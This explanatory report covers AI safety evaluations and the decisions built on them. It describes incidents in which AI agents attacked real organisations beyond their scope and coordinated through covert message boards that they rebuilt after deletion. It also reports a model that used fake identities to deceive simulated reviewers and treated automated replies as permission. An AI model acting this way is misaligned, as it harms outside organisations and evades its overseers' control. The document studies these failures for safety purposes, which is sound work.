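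Anthropic published its own analysis the same day. As Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Anthropic replayed the incident from a point partway through the Mythos 5 transcript. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Since the models faced similar conditions, the test's design can't fully explain the attack. But the other models might never have reached that point on their own, or might have gone wrong somewhere else.

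These results bear on a disagreement reported in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and warned that talk of AI going rogue hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, was more worried that agents from several developers kept choosing routes their operators had not authorised. AISI's decisions did make the attacks possible, as Mitchell says. But telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person made no difference, which suggests that the set-up alone did not cause them.

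Neither October study was independent, because AISI had run the test and Anthropic had made the model. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review the incident, but no such review appears to be public yet.

### Permitted access, accidental access and breakout

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the NCSC, told Scientific American that people were lumping together incidents with different causes. The table separates the incidents by how the agents reached the internet.

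| Type of access | Example | How agents got online | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | AISI's July tests | AISI gave them access to download tools | Limit what agents can do online |
| Accidental | Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests with Irregular | A configuration error left a supposedly closed environment connected | Check the isolation before each test |
| Breakout | OpenAI's internal tests, which led to the Hugging Face breach | Agents exploited a flaw in shared infrastructure | Add further barriers in case one fails |

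Anthropic found its accidental cases by reviewing 141,006 cybersecurity runs. In three incidents, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. The prompt stated that there was no internet connection, so the models had a good reason to think that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* describes how the three models reacted to signs that this was wrong:

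- Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and kept attacking.
- Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all.
- A newer research prototype concluded that the target was real and stopped, though only after going further than Anthropic would have liked.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but the rate is this low mainly because most of those runs probably had no route to the internet. AISI's rate of 10 runs in 122 comes from a test in which every agent had such a route, so comparing the two rates would reveal little about the models.

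Victims may not notice such an intrusion. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that two of the organisations Anthropic reached had not detected the activity. In OpenAI's test with Irregular, the name of a fictional target happened to match a real website, and the model broke into the real one. Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same fault in a single test scenario. SC Media therefore recommends that testing contracts let customers find out later whether a fault affected their runs. This requires testers to record each run's configuration.

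The Hugging Face breach was a breakout that, according to OpenAI, occurred during cybersecurity evaluations of several models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI states that an internal research model was mainly responsible. The agents communicated through unauthorised channels, gained internet access and entered other organisations' systems. Scientific American reports that they had been using an internal OpenAI system as a message board for weeks. When OpenAI deleted the board and revoked the stolen credentials, the agents created another board and resumed working together. Even a working barrier may therefore give only temporary protection if the agents keep running.

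Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI investigating this incident for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), focusing on the events of 7 to 13 July. They confirmed that the agents had coordinated an attack lasting several days. They also state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This outside account is better evidence than OpenAI's alone, but in six days there, three people could examine only part of what happened.

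### What AISI changed

AISI announced three reforms in its August report and published an update on its security changes and remaining work on 1 October. Under the reforms, evaluators must justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is extending them to its cyber ranges.

AISI is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a run. Martin considered the lack of monitoring the common failure in all these incidents. Blocking matters because an agent can send a message long before a person reads the alert. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, likewise said that detecting incidents afterwards would not be enough.

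As a third reform, AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. Evaluators should also assume that a capable model may go beyond its instructions, and limit in advance how much harm it could do.

AISI has also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews. OpenAI promised to review how outside organisations test its models, including their requests for internet access and the conditions under which they must stop a test.

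### What a closed test leaves out

AISI's agents had internet access so they could download tools, but the harm came from posting code, opening accounts and sending messages. A tester could therefore keep much of the benefit by letting agents download from approved sites but not post anything. The protection would be imperfect, because even requesting a file sends some information out. The test would also no longer measure whether an agent could deceive a real person or use online services, as a criminal might.

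AISI ran Zero Energy with no internet access, according to Mathur. The two Astra models still succeeded in all 23 completed runs, partly by building and repairing their own tools. Removing internet access makes a success more convincing, because the agent had no outside help, but it also makes a failure less informative. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed the range, and AISI's runs don't show whether it could have with web access.

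The range also leaves out things that are hard to reproduce in a closed network. Help Net Security lists cloud identity services, real users and the old systems that most organisations accumulate. Some of these would make an attack harder, but others would make it easier. For example, a forgotten server may have unfixed flaws. The result could therefore overestimate or underestimate the danger to a typical company.

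The router fault in Zero Energy made the results harder to interpret, but it did not expose any outsiders because the internet was off. In Irregular's environment, a configuration error let agents into real companies' systems.

### Simulating the outside world

Testers can give an agent simulated websites instead of removing its internet access. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how the company did this for the browsing agent in Chrome. When the agent enters the address of a real website, the sandbox intercepts the connection and a local program sends back an artificial version of the site. Google has built thousands of these sites. Nothing the agent does reaches the public web, and every run starts from the same state, so one agent cannot leave messages for the next.

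Google kept the real addresses because agents became suspicious when a prompt sent them to an obviously artificial one. But it is hard to keep agents from recognizing that they are being evaluated. In an experiment published in April 2026, AISI put an agent in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and worked out a timeline of some of AISI's research.

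In September 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI used a simulation to test whether the model would repeat the July attacks with the cyber classifiers off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the sandbox had no internet access and that the agent received a summary of earlier failed attempts. The agent could then continue with the assigned task or attack simulated outsiders.

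According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra used fake identities to deceive simulated developers and argue against security reviews that had correctly identified its code as malicious. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack.

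Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is an improvement if a person is there to refuse. An operator who leaves the agent running overnight with automatic replies would lose that protection.

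### What the simulated attack rates show

Nobody told Astra to attack outsiders, so the test is evidence about its propensity to do so. It shows that Astra will sometimes attack them after earlier attempts have failed, and it suggests that Astra does this more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both percentages would fit 48 runs per model. If AISI made that many, the 95% intervals would be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

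Completion rates also depend on the agent's skill. An agent that tried to deceive the reviewers and failed would not be counted as completing an attack, so GPT-5.5's rate of zero could reflect a lack of ability as well as a lack of willingness. The share of runs in which an agent *began* an attack would measure propensity better. Completion rates also depend on how easily the simulated reviewers were fooled. The real maintainer in July refused the code, and if the simulated reviewers had been equally careful, the same behaviour might have produced fewer completed attacks.

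The runs began at a point where an attack was unusually likely, so 29.2% is also not an estimate of how often Astra would attack someone during ordinary work. If one ordinary run in 50 reached such a point, and attacks never started any other way, Astra would attack in about 0.6% of ordinary runs. Nobody knows what proportion of ordinary runs actually reach such a point, and the safeguards on the public product should block many of the attempts.

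AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation, and it could bias the results in either direction. In the October experiments, Mythos 5 attacked just as often when told that its target was real, which suggests that the distinction between real and simulated targets made little difference to it. That result may not apply to Astra. In Anthropic's accidental cases, one model stopped after concluding that its target was real, while another continued.

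OpenAI reports that, across its own alignment tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's result, since a model can behave better on average but worse in one kind of situation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in a revision made before AISI published, cautions that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings.

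AISI could build its simulation only because the July incident had revealed what to look for. A developer could also train a model not to repeat that attack, and the model would then do well on the test without necessarily behaving better in new situations. AISI thinks its method could uncover many related failures if evaluators used it on a larger scale, but AISI has no established way to find kinds of failure that earlier models never showed.

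## From results to decisions

After an evaluation, someone has to decide whether to release the model, who may use it, and with which safeguards. If the model broke into a hardened network, the developer knows at least one thing it has to protect against, but if the model failed, the developer has to decide how far to trust that result as evidence that the model can't do it.

### Why ruling a capability out takes more evidence

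One valid success shows that a system can do something, but a failure is convincing evidence of inability only if the elicitation, tools and inference budget were all good enough.

For example, suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can carry out a particular attack. If the model does so once without cheating, the evaluator can be nearly certain, however crude the test was. If the model fails, much depends on the test. Say the evaluator is 80% sure that the elicitation was good enough, and equally sure of the tools and of the budget. If these judgements are independent, there is only a 51% chance (0.8³) that all three were good enough. Assuming that a capable model succeeds only when all three are, the chance that the model has the ability falls from 30% to

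0.3 × 0.49 / (0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7) ≈ 17%

If the evaluator were 97% sure of each, it would fall to about 4%.

A test can help rule out a dangerous capability only if the model does badly on it, so ruling one out becomes harder as models saturate the tests. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had come close to saturating all its tests of AI research skills. A critic quoted by the LessWrong user wunan concluded that the tests provided very little evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration of AI research.

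Developers sometimes avoid the problem by comparing a new model with one they have already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. The comparison saves work, but its conclusion can't be more reliable than the earlier assessment, and a model that is weaker overall may still be better at one dangerous task.

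### Can evaluations ever set an upper limit?

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a system can do but not upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether better elicitation would have revealed more. In the paper's main example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the memory flaws in a security benchmark. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

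A model may learn during a task. An agent that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous procedure when tested on each separately might pick up the missing skills from documents or error messages while attempting the whole. Failing one component test, such as one of those for self-replication, is therefore weaker evidence that the agent cannot complete the full sequence.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations for misuse could work in principle, since evaluators need only find what attackers could find. Evaluators can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it. These advantages disappear if someone steals or publishes the weights. Evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, but they may not match a government with specialist staff, and such a government's abilities are hard to assess because they are secret.

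The argument is much harder to answer when the danger is the AI system acting on its own. A misaligned model might use abilities that no human evaluator brought out. Fine-tuning may not bring them out either, because nobody can write training examples of a kind of attack that humans haven't discovered.

Barnett and Thiergart are right that no set of failed tests proves a model incapable under all conditions. But a developer deciding whether to sell access to a hosted model needs a narrower claim about what its likely customers could do with the model before the next assessment. Redwood Research's conditions for an upper bound are meant to support such a claim.

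Evaluators can also ask for evidence that test scores don't provide. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the measured capabilities might be misleading. This evidence strengthens the negative finding, but the finding then depends partly on trusting the developer. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that a traditional pre-release test cannot establish whether later models have only become better at evading the monitoring, because establishing this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

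### Safety margins and retesting

A *safety margin*, like the buffer Davidson and colleagues suggested, is the gap between the capability level at which a developer adds protections and the level it considers dangerous.

Suppose a company believes that agents become dangerous at a time horizon of 32 hours and decides to act at 8 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the company has eight months to prepare. But if poor elicitation halves the measured horizon, the true horizon is already 16 hours when the test shows 8, and the company has only four months. If progress also becomes twice as fast, it has two months, which is less than the time between quarterly tests.

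The margin depends on *precursor capabilities*, milder abilities that are supposed to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways precursors can fail to provide it. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability may be smaller than expected, so a model crosses it between tests. Or both may appear together because they share a cause, such as a better elicitation method. More frequent testing solves only the first problem. They therefore treat an evaluation as showing the latest point at which a developer must act, and warn against waiting until then.

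A negative result also holds only for the configuration tested. When METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on its predecessor, it specified that no changes relevant to the risk had been made to affordances, architecture or training incentives. If a company later lets such a model rent servers or approve its own code, the earlier finding no longer applies. Small changes don't necessarily require repeating every test, but a new permission should at least lead to new tests of the harms it makes possible.

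### OpenAI's Critical level and the words "cannot rule out"

Safety policies turn test results into decisions by setting *thresholds*, levels of capability at which the developer must add protections. The wording of a threshold determines the burden of proof. A weak test delays protections if the developer must act once tests *demonstrate* a capability, but brings them forward if the developer must act when it *cannot rule out* the capability. The second wording therefore gives the developer a reason to improve its tests.

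OpenAI made both kinds of statement about GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced that its evidence could not rule out that the unreleased model would reach Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its safety policy, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, it announced its finding that Astra was its first model at that level.

The 25 days between the tighter controls and the finding mattered because a Critical model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, a model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. If OpenAI had waited for the finding before tightening its controls, its staff would have worked for nearly a month with a model that might have needed more protection.

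OpenAI began rolling Astra out on 3 September even though it had reached Critical. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers has full access. The decision to release it depended on a separate judgement that the safeguards would work, and a test of the model with its safeguards off cannot support that judgement.

### Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds

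Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's precautions to what its models can do, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. A model can therefore need strong safeguards without reaching CB-2. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2.

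Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, the same level of biology safeguards as Claude Fable 5.1. Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026) reports that organisations can apply to a life sciences verification programme if these safeguards obstruct their research. Anthropic handles cybersecurity requests separately, automatically sending many of them to an older model, Opus 4.8. One release can therefore have different restrictions for different harms and groups of users.

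A threshold protects people only if the safeguards it requires are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological-weapons filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers in the CB-1 threat model. An attacker among the contractors would have faced weaker safeguards than an ordinary customer did, however good the capability tests were.

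### Has AI doubled the pace of research at Anthropic?

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI systems that dramatically accelerate AI research, because such systems could improve their successors faster than people can test and secure them. In the system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of AI development. Six weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

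The dispute began with Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less firm than the public one. Its central estimate was a speedup just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true speedup exceeded 2x.

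METR read both versions. It calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had also objected in May to the previous report, from February, finding that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions, and had not adequately supported its conclusion.

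METR had itself tested Opus 5.5 before release, but that work can't confirm Anthropic's September conclusion. METR (2026) describes a preliminary evaluation with five tasks and 10 business days of access through the ordinary programming interface. METR was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

The investigation behind the November estimate was much more extensive. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, internal surveys and records of merged code. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the results, with much of the evidence removed.

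The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's staff considered this alongside everything else they had seen, including the redacted evidence, and most of those on the project settled on a factor of about 2. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3, a range that reflects their judgement and is not a confidence interval.

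| Evidence | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the benchmark index | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Covers mostly tasks with answers that are easy to check |
| METR staff's overall judgement | About 2 times the earlier rate | Depends on evidence the public can't see |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | About 80% | METR considers it very uncertain |
| Employees' estimates of their own speed | Up to 12 times faster | Informal polls on Slack, answered with little effort |
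| Code merged per person per day | 8 times the level of 2021–2024 | Counts quantity, not quality |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae, METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI mainly helped people do research and seldom made important contributions on its own.

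The last two rows of the table show much larger gains because they each measure only part of the work. If a researcher spends half of each day on coding and AI makes the coding 12 times faster, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 as long, a speed-up of only about 1.8. Experiments also need computing power, which faster coding doesn't increase. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the real gain. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculates from the same figure that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, but he assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree.

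### Why the two conclusions differ

The estimate was at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 card, according to the AI newsletter thezvi, and 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher partly because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training one of them only in September or October.

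Anthropic and METR were also answering different questions. Anthropic's threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI, while METR's headline figure includes every cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, METR's central figure implies that AI alone raised the pace to

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72 times

so the two conclusions could both be correct. For AI alone to have doubled the pace, the total would have to be 2.25 times the earlier rate. That is inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the benchmark data can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

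The word "sustained" leaves more room for disagreement. METR's 1.9 is an average over about a year. If the pace had risen steadily from 1 to 2.8 times the old rate, the average would be 1.9, but the pace would have been more than twice the old rate for the last five months. One evaluator might call that a sustained doubling, while another might wait until the pace had stayed above twice the old rate for a full year.

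The index could overstate or understate progress. METR notes that it may exaggerate progress because it focuses on checkable tasks, and that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. However, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thought, based on her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, that the company had already crossed the threshold. The public evidence is too weak to establish that it had, or to support a confident finding that it had not. The private August report shows that Anthropic itself had doubts. OpenAI's phrase about Astra, "cannot rule out", would have described the evidence better.

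METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months. It was not confident of this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. If no such bottleneck exists, waiting for a more precise estimate could use up much of the safety margin.

### The redacted evidence

In return for access, METR let Anthropic redact any non-public information from METR's reports. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted information. It disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, but acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

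Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he defended them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map" for going faster. That is a plausible reason to withhold the details from the public, but not from a government reviewer bound to secrecy, who could check METR's reasoning without publishing the details.

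Readers also have to consider METR's independence. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organisation accepts no payment for these assessments, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR therefore depends on the companies' goodwill for future investigations. In this case, it still published a conclusion less favourable than Anthropic's own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his. He promised that Anthropic would in the following weeks publish its own analysis, including where it stands against its policy.

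### What European and American guidance asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models and covers many of the weaknesses described above:

- *Elicitation.* Developers should use state-of-the-art methods to avoid underestimating a model and to guard against deliberate underperformance. They should at least match what realistic attackers could do.
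- *Tools.* The scaffold and tools in the test should match those the developer expects people to use with the model.
- *Access.* Evaluators should get enough time, computing power and information, and access to the version with the fewest safeguards where they need it. Developers should normally also bring in qualified outside evaluators, with some exceptions.
- *Safety margin.* When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they should allow for weak elicitation and for later improvements in the model.

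These requirements would rule out a safety claim based only on a chatbot's refusal to answer. But they leave a lot to judgement, because the state of the art changes and a developer has to decide which attackers are realistic.

American guidance focuses more on *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommended assessing marginal risk in its January 2025 draft guidelines on the misuse of powerful AI models. These guidelines are also voluntary. An evaluator following this approach would compare a new model with search engines, textbooks and existing AI models, ideally in a randomised uplift trial.

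The comparison prevents developers from treating a model as dangerous for repeating what any library contains. However, it can miss the combined effect of a series of slightly more capable releases, a problem that Wallace and colleagues raised. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of completing an attack by 2 percentage points over the best existing model, and a developer objects only to increases of more than 5 points. Ten releases would raise the chance by 20 points without any of them failing the test. An evaluator can avoid this by also comparing every model with the tools that existed on a fixed date before the series began.
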